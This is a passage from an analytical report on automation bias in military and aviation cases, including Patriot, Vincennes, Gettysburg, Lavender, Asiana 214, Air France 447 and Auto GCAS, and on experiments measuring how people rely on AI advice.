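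The Army later taught crews that Patriot can be wrong and how to query its classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened their training, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot. Its crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. They mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

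The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes show an aircraft in its assigned airway, transmitting a civilian IFF code and climbing continuously until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Yet shortly before the captain fired, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending and gaining speed. The petty officer's console would have shown the aircraft climbing, and so would the console of the captain's air-warfare adviser, who passed the reports on without looking at his screen. The adviser told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain had less than a minute for the final decision and was concentrating on the gunboats.

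Two military medical specialists suggested that the false reports came from "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is already convinced of something rejects data that contradict it. Automation bias can't explain the reports, because nobody in this chain was following a machine's wrong advice on altitude.

Another possible explanation is that the software confused the crew by changing the airliner's track number, which Aegis uses to identify each aircraft. According to *The Fog of War*, a Navy history (Cox, 2018), the captain asked about the airliner by its old number, which now belonged to an American jet descending toward a carrier. The answer he got accurately described the jet instead. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, also examines this possibility. The official investigators could not fully reconcile the crew's reports with the tapes,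 so the cause of the error remains uncertain. If the track numbers caused it, the problem was confusing software rather than excessive trust in it.

Other parts of the display also made the crew's job harder. The F-14 label came from a military IFF signal, probably sent by another aircraft at the airfield. An operator had aimed the IFF query at the airfield, and the query did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude in real time. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into ways for those screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

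Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude.

The clearest deference to automation that day happened on a different ship. Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides could see on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing, and it gave off none of the electronic signals he expected from an F-14. He concluded that it was an airliner, but he did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave it a better picture. Carlson was right to trust the radar, but he also relied on the Vincennes crew to interpret it, and they had misread it.

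On July 2, sailors surveyed about Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced air-defense system, might well have expressed great confidence in it. Measured delegation would have been low, since people identified the aircraft and the captain himself turned the firing key. Neither measure would have helped predict that the crew, under stress, would listen to one another's reports instead of checking their consoles. A program to make sailors distrust automation would not have solved this either. If the crew had relied more on the altitude readout, the captain would have had better information, though he might still have fired.

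### Similar machines, different habits

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) compares how the Army and Navy used these two systems. Both can identify targets automatically, recommend that a person fire, or fire by themselves unless someone intervenes. They differ mainly in the organizations that use them.

| | Patriot in the Army | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | A single mode | Three sets of rules that crews can switch on separately |
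| Usual role of people | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Several sailors help identify each track and can do so manually even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills | A 1991 manual warned that IFF might malfunction |

CSET concludes that organizations with similar technology can encourage or discourage automation bias through doctrine and training. Its best evidence is that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a shot at a misidentified track. The operator was officially in the loop, but the Army had taught operators to agree with the machine. A measure of delegation based only on the system's mode would have missed this deference.

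The comparison can't show which service had the safer approach. A handful of accidents is too few to judge by, and the crews had different jobs. Patriot crews in Iraq were mainly waiting for ballistic missiles, which left them little time to respond. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster and may reflect what the Navy learned from it.

Distrust of a machine doesn't necessarily make people slower to fire, either. According to the same Navy manual, if time is short and sailors can't get the correct IFF response, they must assume that the contact is an enemy. A sailor who followed that instruction would fire even while doubting the equipment.

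CSET also writes that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. According to Crowe's more precise account, the sensors collected accurate data, but Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify a type of aircraft. The crew had to infer that from the plane's altitude, course and signals.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

A more recent accident shows that sailors can trust equipment that their shipmates know is faulty. On December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It narrowly missed one and destroyed the other, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The Navy released its investigation a year later.

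The ship's crew had tagged the jets as "unknown" and believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. They then mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking the carrier's strike group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed distraction and an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, were working properly. Both systems had been failing for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had come on duty as the jets were returning and didn't know about the IFF fault.

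This resembles an error of omission, because the operators expected IFF to mark friendly aircraft and gave too much weight to the absence of a friendly signal. They should have recognized the jets as friendly from other evidence on the ship. But automation bias is again only part of the explanation, because the new shift trusted the equipment without having been told about its fault. Knowing about the fault would have given them a reason to look further, even without any general lesson about trusting machines less.

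The investigators still held the captain responsible. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes them as finding his decision "neither responsible nor prudent". Navy officers told reporters that the IFF software problem extended well beyond this ship, and that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasizes human factors instead, citing too little training together, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly to stop a mistake. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

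The day before, a count of how often the crew used IFF would have looked normal, and a trust survey might have produced reassuringly high scores. A crew with working equipment could have given the same scores, but its trust would have been well founded, while trust on this ship was dangerous. A more useful test would have been to ask each person coming on duty whether IFF was working and compare the answers with the fault reports.

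### Lavender

The Gettysburg investigators could compare what the crew believed with records of what their equipment was doing. Public evidence about newer AI-assisted targeting is weaker, and much of it comes from anonymous interviews.

The best-known account is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the military had used Lavender, an AI system, to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that early in the war the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct, and then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

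The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Both sides agree that analysts use Lavender, but they dispute what it does and how carefully people check the results. The 20-second reviews and the 10% error rate remain allegations.

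If the officers are right, the length of the review was only part of the problem. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Confirming that a target is male can catch a mistake only when the person marked is a woman. It can't catch a man wrongly marked as a militant, even if the reviewer spends two minutes on the check instead of 20 seconds.

Automation bias would also be an incomplete explanation. According to the officers, their superiors knew the machine made mistakes and authorized them to rely on it; they had not gradually slipped into accepting its output. Those superiors chose to delegate and were responsible for judging whether the expected errors were acceptable when each one could kill someone who was not a militant, as well as that person's family.

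A count of approved targets would have looked like successful adoption under either account, because it would not show how long anyone spent checking each name. The published strike totals for Maven have the same weakness.

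## What has aviation learned about trusting automation?

Aviation has clearer evidence about reliance on automation than armed forces have from combat, because airliners carry flight recorders and researchers can give a pilot a false warning in a simulator without endangering anyone. Experiments and accidents show that trained people often act on a machine's output without checking it. But delegation has also saved lives, through a system on the F-16 that takes control to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

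### The false engine fire

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues ran experiments on automation bias with NASA. In one, airline pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. While preparing for the flight, the pilots had been reminded that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, although they said on a questionnaire afterward that the message alone would not be enough evidence.

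Acting quickly on a fire warning makes sense, since ignoring a real fire can be worse than losing an engine, but glancing at the other indicators would have taken little time. The pilots also tended to falsely remember cues that had never appeared, so asking people whether they checked a machine's output is a poor way to find out.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would help, and found no significant effect. When they looked at the data again, they found that pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. That doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

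In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000, *Accountability and Automation Bias*) found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not help in the same way. If this applies outside the laboratory, a commander who holds people accountable for speed should not expect them to check more carefully.

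### What an imperfect aid gains and loses

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that allows a comparison between the benefits of an automated aid and the errors it causes. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. About half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It was right on 88 of 100 occasions, gave no prompt on six that needed one, and gave a wrong prompt on the other six. The researchers told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

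| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 occasions with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid saw no prompts, and the 6.0 in their column follows from their other scores. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong, for a net gain of about five. The aid is worth having if all errors are equally serious. If the errors it caused were twice as harmful as the ones it prevented, the students would have done better without it.

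The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they thought that it caught about 81% of events and that about 82% of its prompts were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. Yet they followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Researchers in a program that measured only trust would have concluded that the students needed more of it, even though they already relied on the aid too much.

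Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. The aid did not reduce their perceived workload or help them follow the target better. They had become less vigilant without freeing much attention for other work.

Skitka also tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. A second crew member made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each prompt or telling students that they must verify. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong prompts (43%), compared with 3.8 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many events when the aid gave no prompt.

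The participants were students working for course credit, and an airliner's alerting system is wrong far less often than 12 times in 100. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people make mistakes than of how often airline crews make them. Still, the pilots who faced the false engine fire behaved much as the students did.

### Asiana Flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco on a clear day, killing three of its 291 passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, traced the crash to a series of errors that began when the crew let the aircraft get too high on its approach.

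According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he thought would bring the aircraft down faster. The aircraft began to climb instead because he had set a higher target altitude. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports the investigators' view that he had apparently forgotten setting it less than a minute earlier. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally maintains the chosen speed, into a "hold" mode that does not control speed. The cockpit display showed the change, but none of the three pilots noticed.

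All three pilots believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft at its approach speed of 137 knots. In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, Roger Cox, who worked on the investigation, reports that the thrust levers instead stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the aircraft sank from 1,500 feet to 86 feet and slowed from 169 knots to 109. A pilot pushed the levers forward 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137 knots, which was too late.

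The automation had "worked exactly as designed". Boeing created the hold mode so pilots could adjust the thrust without disconnecting the autothrottle. A backup feature that restores speed when the aircraft gets too slow does not work in that mode. Many other 777 pilots did not know this either. Boeing's manual was unclear about it, and the airline's training slides left it out. One instructor had run into the problem and warned his students, including the pilot flying that day, but the airline never put the warning in its manuals.

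The NTSB listed the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor in the crash of Asiana Flight 214. Boeing objected that the system had been through more than 55 million safe landings, according to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*. That record shows that the design rarely leads to a crash, but not how often pilots misunderstood the autothrottle and noticed in time. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's vice chairman, said the crew had over-relied on systems that they "did not fully understand", FlightGlobal reported.

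Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible. Cox found that the pilots had good records and had followed this policy throughout their careers. An airline that judged its crews by how much they used automation would have rated these pilots highly until the accident.

### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. Without consistent speed readings, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, leaving two copilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, at night and in turbulence, while the captain rested.

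The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognized the stall. The displayed speeds had become consistent again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, so for a time the pilots had the readings they needed. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

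The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. The stall became so deep that the computers rejected the speed readings, and the warning stopped. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

The trouble here came from the handover. The crew knew the autopilot had disengaged, so it would be misleading to call this automation bias. Automation that works for thousands of hours gives pilots little practice at the task they must perform when it stops, and it is likely to stop when conditions are bad. Dan Javorsek suggested flight hours per disengagement as a measure of trust in Air Combat Evolution. An aircraft like this one would score very well on that measure, whether or not its pilots could cope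 with the next disengagement.

### Telling the failures apart

People often describe both accidents as cases of too much trust in automation, but they involved at least three problems with different remedies.

| Problem | Flight 214 | Flight 447 | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance: leaving to the machine something a person should watch | The crew did not monitor airspeed | Not after the autopilot disconnected | Monitoring duties, lighter workload |
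| Mode confusion: misunderstanding what the machine is doing | The crew thought the autothrottle was controlling speed | The crew noticed the change in flight controls but may not have grasped its effects | Simpler modes, clearer displays and manuals |
| Weak manual skill: being unable to do the job without the machine | The pilot flying managed the descent poorly | The crew mishandled the aircraft and did not recognize the stall | Practice without automation |

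On Flight 214, each problem made the others worse. If the pilot had managed the descent well, he would have had no reason to change modes in a hurry. If he had understood the hold mode, he would have known to control the speed himself. If anyone had been watching the speed, his misunderstanding would probably have done no harm. CSET divides the causes of automation bias among users, technical design and organizations, and all three contributed here.

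Over-reliance is the hardest of these problems to fix with training. William Bramble, another of the NTSB's investigators, said that practice and training do little to stop busy people from monitoring automation less closely. The crew of Flight 214 were busy with flaps, checklists and a landing clearance while their speed fell. Rosenkrans reports that the pilot monitoring took about 17 seconds to notice and the pilot flying took at least 24.

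Manual flying takes mental skill as well as hand-eye skill. Casner (2014) tested airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator and found that their hand-eye skills had held up fairly well, even among those who seldom flew by hand, but that they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map. This fits Bramble's explanation of Flight 214. Precise electronic guidance normally spares pilots from planning a descent, and the pilot flying had never made a visual approach in a real 777 without that guidance. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation to the board, described him as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills".

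### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter for a few seconds when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fielding it on F-16s in 2014, after decades of work with NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a hard turn. Such crashes had accounted for about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, so they could not help a pilot who had passed out.

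Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it started an escape maneuver at that moment. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain and adds a safety margin. The system intervenes only when the path is about to touch the margin and the pilot has not acted. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and hands back control. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as the maneuver approaches, and the pilot can override it.

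The engineers gave the system three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up could spoil an attack or put the aircraft in the path of another. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, later than an alert pilot would normally pull up. By then, a pilot who is still diving is almost certainly not going to recover.

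Waiting longer to intervene gives up some coverage, because it leaves less room to recover if the map is wrong or the maneuver is unusual, but it can still save more lives. Suppose a cautious version would prevent 95% of ground collisions while switched on, but intervenes needlessly so often that pilots turn it off on 40% of flights. It would prevent 57% of collisions overall. A version that waits longer and prevents only 85% while switched on, but that pilots leave on for 98% of flights, would prevent 83%. The system's effectiveness therefore depends partly on avoiding false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley's work on disuse suggests that operators stop using systems that raise too many.

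For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first years in service. The pilots generally trusted the system because it performed reliably and was reported to have saved lives, but they kept what the researchers called a healthy skepticism. The study also found that the arrowheads on the display could change how pilots flew. If pilots began to use them to judge how low they could safely go, they would lose some of the safety the system had added. Interviews can reveal that risk, but measuring it would require flight data.

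The evidence that Auto GCAS helps is unusually direct. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived toward the ground at high speed. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. By published counts, the system had saved eight pilots and seven F-16s by 2019, and the total has since passed ten pilots. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, but that judgment is fairly safe when the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is seconds from impact.

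Pilots accepted this delegation without a target for how much to delegate. The Air Force could judge the system by crashes prevented, and the decision it handed over was often one that nobody would otherwise have made. A full assessment would also count needless interventions and the crashes the system failed to prevent, and divide both by hours flown. Automation for dogfighting or choosing targets is harder to judge this way, because the pilot is awake and may make a better decision than the machine.

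### What regulators changed

After the Air France crash, aviation authorities put more emphasis on manual flying. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued a notice encouraging it and revised its rules so that airline pilots would fly more maneuvers by hand in training. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to have its pilots fly manually more often, in training and on regular routes. An airline that followed this advice would record less use of automation, but its pilots would be better prepared to use it safely.

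A government and industry working group found in 2013 that automated systems had contributed significantly to safety for many years, but that pilots sometimes relied on them too much and hesitated to intervene. It recommended that airlines base their policies on managing the aircraft's path rather than managing the automated systems, with pilots responsible for the path at all times. Cox argues that pilots need the freedom to move between full automation, partial automation and manual flight, and that a rigid policy takes this away.

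Air France 447 led to more specific changes. Airbus recommended simulator sessions in which crews fly by hand at high altitude and practice the procedure for unreliable airspeed. American guidance on stalls called for realistic simulator exercises that include startle and the sudden disconnection of automatic systems. European regulators also limited when pilots could hand control back to the autopilot. After losing reliable speed readings, a crew must wait until the readings have been consistent for 30 seconds, because reconnecting the autopilot too early could make the aircraft pitch sharply.

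Rules for AI in aviation are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering machine learning that assists people or works with them in a team. The agency classifies AI by how much authority it has, so software that only gives a pilot information is in a different class from software that can act while the pilot supervises.

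## What do experiments show about people relying on AI advice?

People often drop a correct answer because an AI disagrees with it, especially when they are unsure and have no way to check. People who get AI advice usually do better than people who work alone, but on average they do worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

In the experiments closest to military decisions, participants identified targets. The tasks were much simpler than combat, but the researchers knew the right answers and controlled what the machine recommended. Almost none of the participants were serving officers. Some were cadets, and most of the rest were members of the public.

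### West Point cadets identify aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the wings and tail. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then got a second opinion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some of these advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right.

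The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets changed their answer after 14% of recommendations, compared with 23% for the comparison group. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The comparison group hardly responded to the information about testing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that their military education may be the reason.

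Another possible reason is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are usually right have less reason to accept advice than people who are guessing, so the cadets might have switched less often even if they knew nothing about AI.

The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told about testing, but this could not make them more accurate, because the well-tested advisers in this experiment were wrong as often as the others. In a real unit, the same habit would help only to the extent that the test reports were reliable.

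In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the comparison group switched from a correct answer to wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. The rate must have been higher in the trials where people started with the right answer and then got wrong advice, because the mistake was possible only in those trials.

### A little knowledge of AI

The comparison group came from a larger survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It covered about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Australia, including the United States, China and Russia.

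Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with some background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot understand its limits.

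The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, but not whether they were right to do so. A switch counted the same whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that more AI training always brings reliance closer to the right level. If soldiers follow the same curve, a short introductory course could make them rely on AI more, and only longer training would teach them when not to rely on it.

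### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to advice that contains no information. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. They answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

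| | University sample (135 people) | Online sample (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Because most first answers were right, most of the robot's random objections were wrong. Participants couldn't discover this because they got no feedback on their own accuracy or the robot's. They knew the robot could make mistakes, but the online participants rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring to the robot would have made sense if those ratings had been accurate, but they were wrong to believe in its ability without any evidence.

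People who reversed their answers had been less sure of them than people who kept theirs. In the university sample, their average confidence was about 49 out of 100, compared with 66. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 65% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text and 68% of those with a humanoid robot, so the result may also apply to ordinary software.

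These reversal rates look much higher than those in the aircraft experiments, partly because they count only disagreements. The aircraft experiments counted all recommendations. By that measure, participants switched about 30% of the time in the university sample and 35% online, compared with 23% for the young civilians who identified aircraft and 14% for the cadets. One likely reason for the remaining difference is that the people identifying aircraft could compare the picture with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory.

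Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to imitate how armed forces choose targets, and they call for tests on people with military, police or emergency medical experience. The experiment is good evidence that unsure people defer to a machine whose record they don't know, but it is weaker evidence about trained analysts who can re-examine the information.

### Advice without a right answer

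Some military decisions depend on values as well as facts. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months in command exercises with either a humanoid robot or a person as their adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. About six million people would die if they saved all the civilians, and about four million if they saved all the soldiers.

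After the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The share was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original answer.

The dilemma has no agreed answer, so these changes can't be called over-reliance. Some cadets might also have changed their minds because the researchers asked again, and the experiment had no group without advice to test this. But the result matters for DARPA's triage program, In the Moment, which tunes software to a person's priorities. If half of a group will change such a priority after one recommendation, a profile based on a single set of questions may soon be inaccurate.

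*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) separated agreement on a decision from agreement on the reasons for it. The researchers recruited 121 paid online volunteers in the United States and Britain and measured their values with a questionnaire. The volunteers then read advice from three chatbots on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family.

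| Chatbot | Recommended the option the person's values favored | Gave reasons based on the person's values | Share of choices when seeking advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched on both | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Matched on the decision | Yes | No | 29% |
| Matched on the reasons | No | Yes | 40% |

People seeking advice most often chose the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the option they did not favor. They may have wanted a second perspective. The chatbot may also have sometimes agreed with them, because the researchers inferred each person's favored option from the questionnaire and did not ask what the person would do.

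That preference disappeared when participants considered using the chatbots for new tasks, and no chatbot was clearly ahead. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices about which to consult, 27% of choices about which should draft a message and 38% of choices about which should act for them. The 12% and 38% figures cover the same six tasks, so the difference between them comes from the chatbot's role.

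The main comparison in the In the Moment program gave participants no such way to refuse. Park's distinction between decisions and reasons shows another limit of the program, which matches software to people by their choices, even though two parties can make the same choice for different reasons. For example, a medic and an algorithm might both treat a wounded comrade first, the medic because the wound is severe and the algorithm because the patient belongs to the unit. If a prisoner then arrived with a worse wound, the medic would treat the prisoner first, but the algorithm would still choose the comrade.

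### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used AI that classifies or predicts rather than generates text. In October 2026, the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies.

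Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
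| Experiments behind the second comparison | 106 | 54 |

Stronger models have therefore not removed the shortfall. The 2026 figure is not enough to conclude that the shortfall has grown, because the margins of error overlap and leaving out the most unusual experiments shrinks the estimate to −0.20. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, so it probably doesn't reflect the newest models.

The 2024 analysis found that the result depends on who is better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% and people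 with the AI 90%. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

If that is right, a surgeon using triage software might resemble the bird identifiers, and a soldier with little medical training might resemble the people reading hotel reviews. The software would still help the soldier, but the soldier would overrule some of its good advice.

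These experiments are not enough to justify removing the person wherever the AI performs better on average. They measured performance on the researchers' tasks, which leaves out legal responsibility and may leave out rare disasters. An armed force also has to know beforehand whether the person or the AI will perform better, and that can change when an enemy changes tactics.

The shortfall is also avoidable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that when decisions have checkable answers and AI already makes them better than people do, adding people has repeatedly made the results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. In the 2026 meta-analysis, results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison can't establish the cause.

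*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a standard algorithm proposed how much stock to order, a language model revised the proposal, and a person made the final decision. This combination scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, one without the person and one without the language model.

### Do explanations help?

An explanation helps people judge AI advice better only if it makes wrong advice easier to recognize. Park and colleagues cite earlier evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept advice whether or not it is correct.

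A hypothetical example shows why this can go unnoticed. An AI advises people on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80. Without explanations, people accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and get 68 questions right. With explanations, they accept 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, and get 74 right. Their score rises even though they accept more of the wrong answers. If the AI were right on only 40 questions, the same explanations would lower their score from 64 to 62.

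This may help reconcile the two meta-analyses. The first found that explanations had no significant effect, while the second found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. If the newer AI was usually right, people could have gained just by agreeing with it more often.

Clinicians, too, sometimes favor AI advice that is wrong. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 315 cases, mostly from medical exams and textbooks. They compared OpenAI's o3 model using tools such as literature search, whose steps they could see, with the same model without tools and with an older model. They preferred the tool-using version's reasoning in 84% of cases. Some of this extra trust was deserved, since that version was right in 35% of cases and the version without tools in about 22%. But in 24% of the cases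 where the tool-using version was wrong, the physicians still ranked its answer as the one they would most readily adopt.

That figure probably overstates the danger. The physicians had to rank three answers, so even if all three were wrong, they had to put one first. They also treated no patients and only stated what they would be willing to adopt. The study is weaker evidence of how often doctors would act on an AI's mistakes than of the persuasive effect of showing its research steps.

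### What people report and what they do

People's reported trust in an AI and their reliance on it can change by different amounts. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies. In one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, people's trust ratings fell after the AI made errors, but their reliance on it fell less. A researcher who had only the ratings would have overestimated the drop in reliance.

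The West Point cadets and the comparison group had similar average trust scores (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the cadets changed their answers far less often. The cadets were more excited about AI and also more worried about its dangers, which a single trust score doesn't show.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance directly, and argues that measures of trust can't replace such measurements. Researchers' attempts to improve reliance worked in seven studies, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used people without relevant expertise, as did the 263-person triage study, so designers of military software have little evidence about what would improve experts' reliance.

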